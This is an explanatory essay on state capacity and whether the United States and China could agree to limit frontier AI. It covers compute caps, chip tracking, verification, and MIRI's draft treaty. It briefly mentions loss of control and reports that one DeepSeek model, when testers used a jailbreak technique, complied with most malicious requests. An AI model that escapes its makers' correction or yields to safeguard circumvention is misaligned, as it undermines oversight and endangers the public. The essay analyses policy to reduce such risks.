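# State capacity and international agreements to restrain advanced AI

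## State capacity, AI treaties and the two leading powers

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions across its territory, such as collecting a tax, enforcing a law, counting the population or building a railway. Political scientists use it to explain why countries differ in economic growth, public health and civil peace. It also bears on artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China are competing to build frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, and some researchers want them to agree on limits. China has a long record of building quickly and at scale. People disagree about what that record implies for an agreement, and the same question arises in Beijing about American strength.

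### What state capacity is

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished despotic from infrastructural power, and much of the later literature starts from this distinction. Despotic power is the range of actions a ruling elite can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to penetrate society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. A Chinese emperor had almost unlimited despotic power over the subjects he could reach, but most lived beyond his reach. A modern democracy cannot arbitrarily execute people, but it collects income tax before wages are paid and holds records on nearly every resident.

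Mann crossed the two kinds of power to get four types of state. Feudal states have little of either, and imperial states have despotic power without much reach. Bureaucratic states, among which he placed the capitalist democracies, have reach without despotic power. Authoritarian states have both. On this scheme the United States is bureaucratic and China is authoritarian. Mann suggested, however, that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably lost some reach by being despotic. Neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

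In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman (2021) keep Mann's infrastructural power as the core of state capacity and leave out despotic power, which has more to do with regime type. They divide state capacity into three dimensions. Extractive capacity is the ability to raise revenue. Coercive capacity is the ability to keep order and defend borders. Administrative capacity covers competent officials, record keeping, monitoring and the regulation of commerce. The administrative dimension may matter most for treaties. Hanson and Sigman cite Wade Cole's 2015 argument that it helps states enforce human rights treaties and that other types of capacity do not.

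Nobody can observe capacity directly, so Hanson and Sigman estimated it from 21 indicators, such as tax revenue, the frequency of censuses and expert ratings of the civil service, for up to 163 countries a year between 1960 and 2015. Their model treats each indicator as a noisy reading of a hidden quantity:

x = c + λy + ε

Here x is a country's score on one indicator in one year, y is its hidden capacity in that year, λ is the strength of the link between the two, c is a constant and ε is error. They also tried models with two and three hidden quantities, but only the model with one gave stable results. Revenue, force and administration are different in theory but hard to distinguish across countries. The resulting estimate correlates strongly with ratings of bureaucratic quality (0.81) and hardly at all with the number of police officers per head (0.03).

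### Why the indices disagree about China

China fits common measures of state capacity poorly. One such measure is the share of tax revenue that comes from income tax, since a government needs good records and enforcement to collect it. In *State capacity and the income tax*, Batson (2022) found that individual income tax made up 4.8 per cent of China's tax revenue, compared with 6.3 per cent in Nicaragua and 7.3 per cent in Mali. He noted that China, unlike those two countries, has a rover on Mars. He attributed the low figure largely to politics, since Beijing exempts most poorer people from income tax and tolerates a good deal of evasion by the rich. China does collect value-added tax on a large scale, at 30.2 per cent of tax revenue against an average of 20.3 per cent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The United States has no value-added tax, so it would score zero on that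 measure. China also raises a lot of money outside the tax system, through land sales by local governments and through state-owned companies.

Other indices rest on opinion. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (World Bank, 2025) draws on 35 sources, including household and business surveys and expert assessments. The Lowy Institute's *Government effectiveness* table, which uses these indicators, puts the United States at the 88th percentile for 2023 and China at the 74th. Indices of this type can also disagree. PONARS (2011), a network of scholars who study Eurasia, pointed out that for 2005 the World Bank rated China and Russia about equally corrupt, while Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, rated China half as corrupt as Russia.

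Vaccaro, in *Measures of state capacity*, compared seven common indices and found that they correlate strongly. But swapping one for another can completely change a study's conclusions, because the indices differ widely on some countries. How much they disagree depends on what goes into each index and on how capable the country is. An older dispute about what to count underlies these differences. Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, rejected measures of output in favor of a bureaucracy's resources, professionalism and autonomy. According to the World Bank blog post *How can we measure state capacity?*, others would judge a state by the health and schooling it delivers.

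The indices are of little use for questions about AI. Hanson and Sigman's series stops in 2015, and we cannot infer from a gap of 14 percentile points in general effectiveness whether either government could find every large data centre in its territory.

### Capacity and willingness

The tax figures also show that a measure of what a state can do may easily reflect what it chooses to do. Both Broadstreet's *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy* and Hanson and Sigman stress that states do not always use all the capacity they have. Anyone who judges a state only by its effects on society may therefore mistake a decision not to act for an inability to act. Likewise, if Washington leaves its AI companies alone, that is weak evidence that it could not restrain them, and even if Beijing could close a laboratory overnight, it might not want to.

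General state capacity may also fail to carry over to a particular field, so a state can rank near the top of every general index and still have little experience in supervising AI. Chatham House, a London policy institute, says regulators mostly lack the computers and technical staff to test companies' models independently, and the legal authority to demand details about them. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Chatham House estimates is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week.

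The popular version of the comparison between the two countries comes from *Breakneck* (2025) by Dan Wang, an analyst of Chinese technology. Wang calls China an engineering state, whose leaders respond to problems by building, and the United States a lawyerly society, whose elite is better at stopping things than at getting them done. He also criticizes China's approach, tracing the one-child policy and the harsh Covid lockdowns to the same habit of treating society as something to engineer.

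One objection is that the contrast attributes to a professional outlook what may be the result of how the ruling party is organised. Batson, writing three years before the book appeared, described China as a Leninist party-state, in which a single disciplined party reaches into companies and civic groups, governs more by political directive than by law, and regularly mobilises the whole society in campaigns. If the party's organisation explains the bridges and the mass testing, China's building record is good evidence that the country can mobilise, but weaker evidence that it can apply a dull technical rule evenly for twenty years, as an AI agreement would require.

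### What an AI treaty would limit

An AI treaty would be a binding agreement between states to hold AI development below some limit. The obvious place to set a limit is training, the long computation in which a developer adjusts a model's billions of numerical settings (its weights) to fit a huge body of data. Compute is the computing power that this takes. Engineers count it in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and the total for one training run is roughly:

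number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × share of the chips' speed in actual use

The H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training. Ten thousand H100s running for 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed would carry out about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A thousand would reach the same total in 1,000 days. A cap on training compute is therefore of little use unless someone knows who owns the chips and how long they have been running, so proposals usually cover chips and data centres as well. Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same performance.

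The remaining target is research into better training methods. These methods get the same ability out of less compute, so a fixed cap on compute allows more capable systems every year unless the parties keep lowering it or also restrain the research. Limits on research would be the hardest to check, because a new training method may start with a few people and a modest number of chips, without the land, cooling and power line that a data centre needs.

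Supporters of a treaty are concerned about catastrophic risks. One is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues ends its makers did not intend and they can no longer correct it. Another is that a model could help a small group engineer a pathogen, and a third is a cyberattack large enough to disable power grids or hospitals. Any of these harms could cross borders, so a country that holds back alone gives up the benefits of the technology and remains exposed to whatever others build. At a British summit in 2023, more than 20 governments, including those of the United States and China, acknowledged dangers from misuse and loss of control and agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". That acknowledgement does not commit them to any limits, and experts still disagree about how likely loss of control is. National laws can address some misuse without a treaty, so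 the argument for a treaty is strongest where building the system is itself dangerous.

A limit also needs verification, so that each party can check that the others are keeping the agreement. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five international arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses and concluded that verification was essential. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites, and the START treaties let Washington and Moscow inspect each other's arsenals. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union breached it with a weapons programme that stayed secret until defectors exposed it.

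Inspectors may learn things that the host wants to protect. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected one proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention out of concern for proprietary information. Chatham House sees a similar obstacle in AI, judging that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. Detecting a violation also does not guarantee enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency reports violations to the UN Security Council, and the Council and its members decide on any punishment.

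Any such treaty would need the United States and China, because they have most of the industry it would restrain. Chatham House describes both as far ahead of the rest of the world. It puts China's expected AI investment in 2025 at $98 billion and reported private investment in the United States at $110 billion, though the American figure leaves out public money and the two are not strictly comparable. If either country stayed outside, frontier development could continue there. A limit on chips would also have to cover manufacturers elsewhere, above all Taiwan's TSMC. Chatham House considers an enforceable agreement politically untenable for both governments at present, but willingness can change faster than capacity, and the two governments have held talks on AI since 2024.

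### Four abilities under one name

People who call a state capable of handling advanced AI may mean any of four abilities. The first is the ability to build AI, which depends on industrial capacity, meaning the chips, data centres and electric power that a country's government and firms can together produce. The second is the ability to bind its own firms, which depends on administrative capacity, meaning inspectors, records and penalties that companies fear. The third is the ability to hide a project from foreign governments. The fourth is the ability to watch other states, partly through national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own tools of observation, such as satellites and signals intelligence.

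These abilities can help or hurt an agreement. A rival's ability to build advanced AI makes an agreement worth having, since limits on a country that could never reach the frontier would achieve nothing, but it also makes cheating more dangerous, because a strong builder could pull ahead soon after breaking its promise. The ability to bind firms helps, because a government that cannot control its laboratories cannot deliver what it signs. The ability to hide a project hurts, because the other side has less reason to believe a country that hides things well. The ability to watch a rival makes it easier to sign without trust, though how much easier depends on how well the rival can hide.

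Binding and hiding draw on much the same resources: loyal officials and control over companies and information. A government that becomes better at making its laboratories obey may also become better at keeping their work secret. Hanson and Sigman's results suggest that states strong in one area tend to be strong in others, although their data cover the general functions of government, not AI specifically. It would therefore be a mistake to treat capacity as a single quantity that makes an agreement steadily more or less likely as it grows.

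### Three views of a capable rival

Those who want the United States to stay ahead argue that China can build fast enough to exploit any American pause, so keeping a lead is safer. Those who want an agreement argue that only a government with real control over its firms can keep a promise to restrain them, so China's capacity makes it a possible partner. Others doubt that China's strength explains much of the race, because they think American companies, investors and officials would drive it even if China were weaker.

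The disagreement turns on questions that evidence can at least narrow:

- Does a stronger rival lead to racing, that is, to developing faster or with less safety work than a country would otherwise choose?
- How close is China's AI industry to the frontier, and is its government trying to reach superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work?
- Can each government make its own companies and officials obey a limit?
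- Could a capable state run a forbidden project without the other side finding out?
- Would a state keep an agreement that it had the power to break?
- Do the two governments have agencies that could run one?

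## The case for staying ahead of a capable rival

Those who want the United States to stay ahead treat China's capacity to build as the main reason against holding back. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, gave the argument its best-known early form in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024. He expected superintelligence within the decade, thought it would bring a decisive military advantage, and wanted an American lead long enough to leave time for safety work. The essays are now history, because companies, think tanks and officials have restated the reasoning for the conditions of 2026. It runs as follows:

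1. China can mobilise industry on a huge scale and will catch up if the United States slows down.
2. Advanced AI will give decisive power to the country that has the best of it.
3. No agreement can reliably bind China.
4. Therefore, if the United States restrains itself, it hands the lead to China.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If China could not catch up, a pause would do the United States little harm. If AI gave only an ordinary commercial advantage, losing the lead would be bearable. And if China would reliably keep a promise, the two countries could slow down together.

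People who make this argument usually describe China as behind the United States in AI but still strong. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the Chinese were "substantially behind us but they have a very advanced AI industry", according to The Star's *Bessent to CNBC* (2026). *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the AI developer Anthropic, calls China the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories pursuing frontier AI. It credits China with world-class researchers, cheap energy and tens of billions of dollars in state money for AI and chips.

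Claims differ about how much power a lead in AI would bring. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that whichever country builds the biggest AI industry will set the world's standards for the technology and gain "broad economic and military benefits", which the consulting firm American Global Strategies (2026) quotes with approval. Scott Bessent went further in April 2026, saying "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over" (Fort Worth Star-Telegram, *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*). *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Washington policy institute CSIS, reports that strategic planners expect a "hundred-year dynasty" for the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks.

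### Rejecting treaties outright

People who accept the argument disagree about whether to negotiate at all. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose negotiating in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia. They give two reasons why China favours arms control for AI. One is that "Beijing intends to cheat". They argue that the rule of law would make American companies more or less obey a treaty, while Communist Party members would make sure that Chinese companies did not. The other is that China is behind in models and chips, so it gains from any rule that slows the leader while China tries to speed up.

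Dodge and Hochberg accept that the party could control Chinese companies, but they think it would use that control to get around the treaty. As evidence of intent, they cite China's conduct under trade agreements, German violations of the Versailles Treaty, and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. Only the trade record concerns China, and a government that protects its home market may still behave differently when breaking a promise could start an arms race.

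They also consider verification "almost impossible". An inspector can count missiles, but the same AI model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". (According to a note at the end of the paper, Claude largely wrote the section containing this passage, from ideas that arose in one author's conversation with it.) This is a strong argument against a treaty that limits how people use AI, but a weaker one against a cap on training, which would limit chips and data centres. Dodge and Hochberg reply that computing time, model weights and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped either.

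That reply is hard to reconcile with their own policy. They want Washington to go as fast as possible while denying China, Russia, Iran and North Korea advanced chips (including "the chips already in the wild"), chipmaking tools, cloud access, software and talent. Enforcing this requires knowing where the chips are. They describe smuggling through Singapore and Chinese use of foreign cloud services as proof that nobody could enforce a treaty, yet they think governments could close the same routes with more rigorous policing. Better policing of chips would also make a treaty easier to verify. Denial has the advantage of not needing China's consent, but it is temporary. The estimates they cite give the chokepoints a half-life of five to ten years, and they expect the longer figure only with good policy.

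### A lead first, then talks

Anthropic also wants to keep advanced chips from China, but it supports talks on AI safety and expects them to go best when the United States has a large advantage. In its paper, the company says American models were at least several months ahead in May 2026 and that quick action could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It illustrates the choice with two scenarios for 2028, when it expects AI to be transforming economies and armies.

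In the first scenario, the United States has tightened its export controls, paid for their enforcement and disrupted the copying of American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. China does not match a major American advance from 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world economy runs on American AI, democracies write the rules for AI, and the United States can use its advantage to seek China's cooperation on AI governance and trade.

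In the second scenario, Washington has left the gaps in its controls or loosened the controls themselves. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster across its economy, army and security services. Chinese hackers have got into more of the world's infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba win customers in poorer countries with cheaper data centres and models that are good enough. Much of this depends on American chips that China bought, smuggled or rented abroad.

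Anthropic bases these policies on its view that Chinese laboratories have stayed close partly through smuggled chips and foreign data centres, and partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It says they collect those outputs through thousands of fraudulent accounts. The company wants Washington to act against smuggling, remote use of foreign data centres and sales of chipmaking equipment. It also wants a law making clear that such distillation is illegal, more information-sharing between American laboratories about distillation attempts, and support for exports of American AI. The government has since acted on one of these requests. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November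 2026.

The company also argues for a lead on safety grounds. When rivals are close, firms feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Chinese laboratories also publish less about safety. In 2025 only 3 of the 13 leading ones released any evaluation results. A US government testing centre found that, when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

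Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would gain commercially from these policies, which is a reason to check its premises carefully. Its scenarios also assume part of its conclusion, since they pair tight controls with a large American lead and loose ones with near-parity. Neither scenario covers the possibility that Washington tightens the controls and China catches up anyway, or that both governments accept limits. Jensen Huang, who led the chipmaker Nvidia until the autumn of 2026, expected something like the former. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that opponents of the controls such as Huang argue that they speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency. Anthropic answers that Beijing started its big chip programmes years before the controls and that Chinese chipmakers remain far behind.

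### The official line in Washington

The American government has cited its lead over China mainly to argue against domestic rules. In November 2025 President Trump asked Congress for one federal standard instead of 50 state ones, warning that otherwise "China will easily catch us" (Quartz). In May 2026 he put off signing an executive order on AI, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead (Dang and Quaggin, *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep 'lead' over China*). In June David Sacks, until recently the White House adviser on AI, warned against an "FDA for AI", meaning an agency that would have to approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

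Trump did sign a milder order in June, which set up voluntary government testing of powerful models 30 days before release, rather than the 90 days in the earlier draft. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets this order and a national security memorandum issued the same week as a turn towards caution. But when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for some guardrails but said that losing the edge to China would threaten national security.

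Bessent has made the most developed official case for combining competition with talks. In May 2026 he said that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he did not think there would be discussions if China led (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He repeated the point in June and concluded that America must stay ahead (The Asia Business Daily, *US Treasury Chief Predicts Oil Price Drop, Slower Inflation as Hostilities End*). Like Dodge and Hochberg, he argues that China wants to talk because it is behind, but he favors talking while continuing to compete, whereas they would refuse to talk.

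By November, the talks had led Trump and Xi Jinping to agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says that competition would not affect this agreement, and in the same interview he calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two positions are compatible because the agreement covers how armies use AI, not what each country may build. A limit on development would require the leader to give something up. If talks depend on the lead, the United States has to protect it for as long as it wants to talk, so Bessent's reasoning gives Washington no point at which to accept such a limit.

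Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, disputes the claim that regulation would lose the United States its lead. For four years China had the most burdensome AI regulations in the world, yet it largely caught up with the United States. Since 2023 Chinese developers have had to register public models and test them on thousands of sensitive questions, at least 90 per cent of which the models must answer acceptably. Some releases were delayed for months. Sheehan attributes China's progress to talent, capital and engineering rather than to regulation. His comparison is good evidence that testing rules need not ruin an AI industry, but much weaker evidence about the effects of a cap on training, which China has never imposed. A defender of the official line could add that delays harm a follower less than a leader, because a follower can copy work that others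 have already done.

### How decisive the advantage would be

Scholars of war have criticised the second premise. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers on how a race to AGI would affect relations between nuclear powers. In it, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI could let a country destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a perfect defence against them. The attacker could never rehearse such an operation under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, randomised movements and systems cut off from any network. So even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass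 destruction, a danger that an American lead over China would not remove.

Supporters of a lead can reply that their case does not require conquest. Anthropic stresses automated censorship and surveillance, military uses short of nuclear war, and hacking. Its own Mythos Preview model, released to selected partners in April 2026, can find and combine software flaws without human help, and the company asks what would have happened if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first. These are serious advantages. But Anthropic also says in the same paper that the competition has no finish line, which weakens the case against a pause. Even a short pause is reckless if losing means "game over", but a country that falls a few months behind in a contest without an end can recover. The best answer for supporters of a lead is that AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, so an early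 advantage grows by itself. Their case then depends on how fast that feedback is.

False beliefs about decisive power can also do harm. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that leaders will act on what they expect of AGI, whatever it can actually do. A government that thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might attack the rival's AI facilities first. If the United States had a two-year lead, which Washington would see as a safety margin, Beijing could conclude that it had little time left to act.

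### When both sides hold the argument

The same four-step argument can be made from China's side by changing the names. The Chinese version is that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. A planner in Beijing can say that the United States mobilises capital and chips on a scale nobody else can match, that AI will decide the balance of power, and that American promises may not outlast an election. When Mythos Preview appeared, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic compared it to "a fully automatic Gatling gun" facing people who were still sharpening swords. Xi's public emphasis is different. At his meeting with Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, he called for coordination against AI's risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the Global Times.

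If both governments act on this argument, they create a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make the other less safe and provoke a response. The new American chip rules came out days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University says that the summit would not change America's basic choice to compete. CSIS expects China to respond to the controls by concentrating its computing power in a few huge clusters and concealing its progress, perhaps for one to two years at a time. If this forecast by an American analyst is right, pursuing a lead makes China's programme harder to monitor and any later agreement harder to verify.

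Supporters of an American lead answer the charge of symmetry by arguing that democracies, rather than all countries, should try to lead, because an authoritarian government would use AI for repression. Dodge and Hochberg add that American and Chinese political goals would conflict even if neither country feared the other's technology. This explains why an American or a European might prefer an American victory, but it gives China no reason to stop competing, so the strategy works only if the United States can hold China back against its will. For that reason, both Anthropic and the treaty-rejecters make chip controls central to their strategy, and much of their case depends on how well those controls work.

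Sarah Kreps, also writing in the collection, argues for speed regardless of who wins. She sees the greatest danger in a long period before AGI in which neither side knows what the other can do, and argues that a faster and more open race could shorten it. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks speed itself is dangerous because it rewards companies and countries for cutting corners. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, so it would not apply to a race in which China hides its clusters and American laboratories guard their methods.

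### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both present a lead as time that the leader can use. In the simplest case, the United States stops for some months while China continues at its previous pace:

remaining lead = present lead − length of the pause

Bessent put the lead at three to six months in April 2026, according to the Miami Herald. A three-month pause would reduce that to between zero and three months. It would leave three to six months on Sacks's estimate of six to nine, and nine to 21 months if the lead were the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. A larger lead therefore allows a longer pause, which is a real argument for the lead-first strategy. In August Trump said that America was ahead "by a lot", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*. If he is right, a pause would use up a smaller share of the lead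 than his advisers' figures suggest.

But a lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to let it shrink, and under step 4 of the argument any shrinkage is a defeat. Sacks's warning that every month counts would apply equally to a 20-month lead, since a capable rival would still be catching up. Anyone who plans to let the lead shrink later would have to state in advance how large a lead is enough. Anthropic's scenarios provide a target size for the lead, but they do not specify when the United States should slow down or what it should then offer Beijing.

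The subtraction may also exaggerate what the United States would lose by pausing. If Chinese laboratories stay close by distilling American models, they could catch up using existing models, but moving ahead would require original research and far more chips, which Anthropic says they lack. A pause would then end the American lead without giving China one. Supporters of a lead can answer that parity is bad enough, since the second scenario warns about exactly that, and that China's researchers are good enough to make advances without American models to copy.

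Several competing companies hold the national lead, and a company that pauses alone loses ground to its American rivals first. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* reports that Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the best way to slow the pace was "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies", because it would cover the unwilling ones too. He also wanted democracies to coordinate their safety standards and to negotiate with "authoritarian powers" such as China, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Sacks estimated that the lead was then still well short of the 12 months that Amodei's company had set as its goal in May.

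Sacks answered that a company that finds its own models frightening should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected an attempt to write rules that would hamper newer competitors. Trump called the warnings a hoax and said winning would itself help with the risks. Their position leaves safety to each company's judgement. It also removes the most direct way to use the lead they want to protect, which is for American companies to slow down together under common rules. Without such rules, they could do so only through a voluntary pact that any of them could leave.

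## The case that a capable rival makes an agreement possible

Supporters of an agreement accept that China can build quickly, but they see this as a reason to seek a treaty. They argue that a treaty is useful when the rival can build advanced AI, and possible when its government can make the builders stop. They believe Beijing can shut down a profitable industry by order, and a government that can do that can presumably also hold an industry below a limit.

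A strong rival also makes an unchecked race worse for the leader. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, and they think that making it safe could take decades. If they are right, even the 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would be far too short, and racing to keep it would only bring the danger closer. Someone who thinks a year of safety work would be enough has much more reason to protect a lead. Much of the disagreement between the two camps stems from different estimates of how long that work would take.

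Scher and colleagues think a pact between only the United States and China would last a couple of years before another developer reached the frontier. They expect the two powers to bring in other countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and to use sanctions and visa bans where those offers fail. Barnett (2026), who works at the same institute, relies on the same arrangement in *The Closing Window*, but warns that it would weaken if AI development spread to more countries or if fewer governments aligned themselves with either power.

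### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. They say that they are not policymakers, that their numbers are guesses and that neither government would sign today. The draft still helps in judging the argument, because each article works only if the parties have certain capabilities.

Articles I and II contain the definitions and the basic promise, which is that parties would neither build superintelligence nor let anyone under their jurisdiction build it. Each party therefore needs the legal power to forbid it at home. Article III creates an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China and which decides by consensus. A technical body does the daily work. Its director-general can change a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.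 Under Article XIV, other states may recommend amendments, but only the Council can adopt them. These articles depend on Washington and Beijing keeping a common policy through changes of leadership, and on their having enough influence to make other governments accept rules they have no vote on.

Article IV would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand, use only methods from an approved list, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. (The commentary is looser and describes these runs as needing only a report, not approval.) Smaller runs would be free of oversight. Existing models could receive no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

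The ban in Article IV is strict enough to cover DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in mid-2025, which took about three times the permitted compute to train. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed would reach the limit in about three days. The article therefore depends on each government being able to stop its firms, even the richest, from doing the work that attracted their investors.

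Under Article V, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to sit in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues chose the number partly from the time such a group would need to reach the training limits. At a lower numerical precision and half of full speed, each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second:

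16 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 630,000 seconds ≈ 10²² FLOP

That is about a week, whereas the same chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them, but governments would have 120 days to find and register every larger group of chips. This requires basic administrative capacity: sales records, a register, and officials who check it.

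Article VI extends the tracking to new chips, from the factory to the data centre, and parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. The chip industry has few suppliers, which makes this easier. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips used for AI, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them. Washington and Beijing therefore need influence over companies in other countries. Taiwan's status is a difficulty, but Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

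Article VII provides for continuous checks on what the chips are doing. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of the declared work. They could also require connections between chips that are fast enough to run a finished model but too slow to train a new one. If nobody could verify what a facility was doing, its operator would have to switch it off. Each state must therefore be able to admit a rival's inspectors to valuable and sometimes secret sites while controlling what else they might see there. Strong control at home is not enough for this, and a government skilled at hiding things may be especially bad at it.

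Articles VIII and IX restrict research on better training methods, ways of spreading a training run over many small sites, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. The United States and China would interview researchers, track their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Enforcing these articles requires the state to control people and ideas. China's government has more practice at this, while American courts have never settled whether Washington can make knowledge produced by private citizens secret from the moment of its creation, as a 1946 law does for knowledge about nuclear weapons.

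Article X relies on three sources to find violations: each state's own intelligence, whistleblowers, and up to 20 inspections of suspected sites per country each year, with access within 24 hours. The parties would offer whistleblowers asylum and promise not to punish them, so China would have to let its citizens report state secrets to an international body that passes everything to the United States, and the United States would have to allow the reverse. Inspections need the Council's consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own sites. The consensus rule would make it equally hard for the Council to find either of them in violation under Article XI.

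Article XII partly fills this gap by letting a single party act on credible evidence. Except in emergencies, that party should first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, it could sabotage a project by hacking, seize chips or bomb a facility, and the other parties promise not to treat this as aggression. The agreement between the two leading powers would therefore depend on each one's ability to monitor the other and do it serious harm. Scher and colleagues cite the sabotage and bombing of Iran's nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents. Both countries were far weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons. It is hard to believe that China or the United States would let the other bomb its data centres without responding, even if it had signed the agreement.

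Article XIII lets the technical body test the models that parties train, so that it can lower the thresholds if smaller models become dangerous. This testing requires examiners as competent as the developers. Article XV allows a state to leave after 12 months' notice, but the state would first have to remove or disable its large groups of chips and its equipment for making advanced ones. A government that has decided to leave has little reason to do that. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear weapons program despite sanctions. They mention a stronger option in which each side could permanently shut off the other's chips.

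The same rules would affect the two countries differently. Everyone could keep running existing models, the best of which are American. The research restrictions would hold China's chipmakers near their present level, well behind TSMC, and the consensus rule would give Washington a veto over sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Beijing could reasonably see such a freeze as a way to make the American lead permanent.

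### Plans that slow AI down

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, offers China more. Its *AI 2040* describes Plan A, in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence altogether but can slow it down until the world is ready.

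AI would still advance a long way under Plan A. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, the pause comes only in the mid-2030s, when AI systems outperform top human experts. Until then, countries would cap growth at one doubling a year through a trading scheme for compute. The critic Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, says the plan would put roughly 99 per cent of the world's AI compute under declaration and monitoring within about three years. Chinese companies would get access to algorithms and time to catch up. Some Chinese data centres would be in Canada and some American ones in Mongolia, where the other side could easily destroy them.

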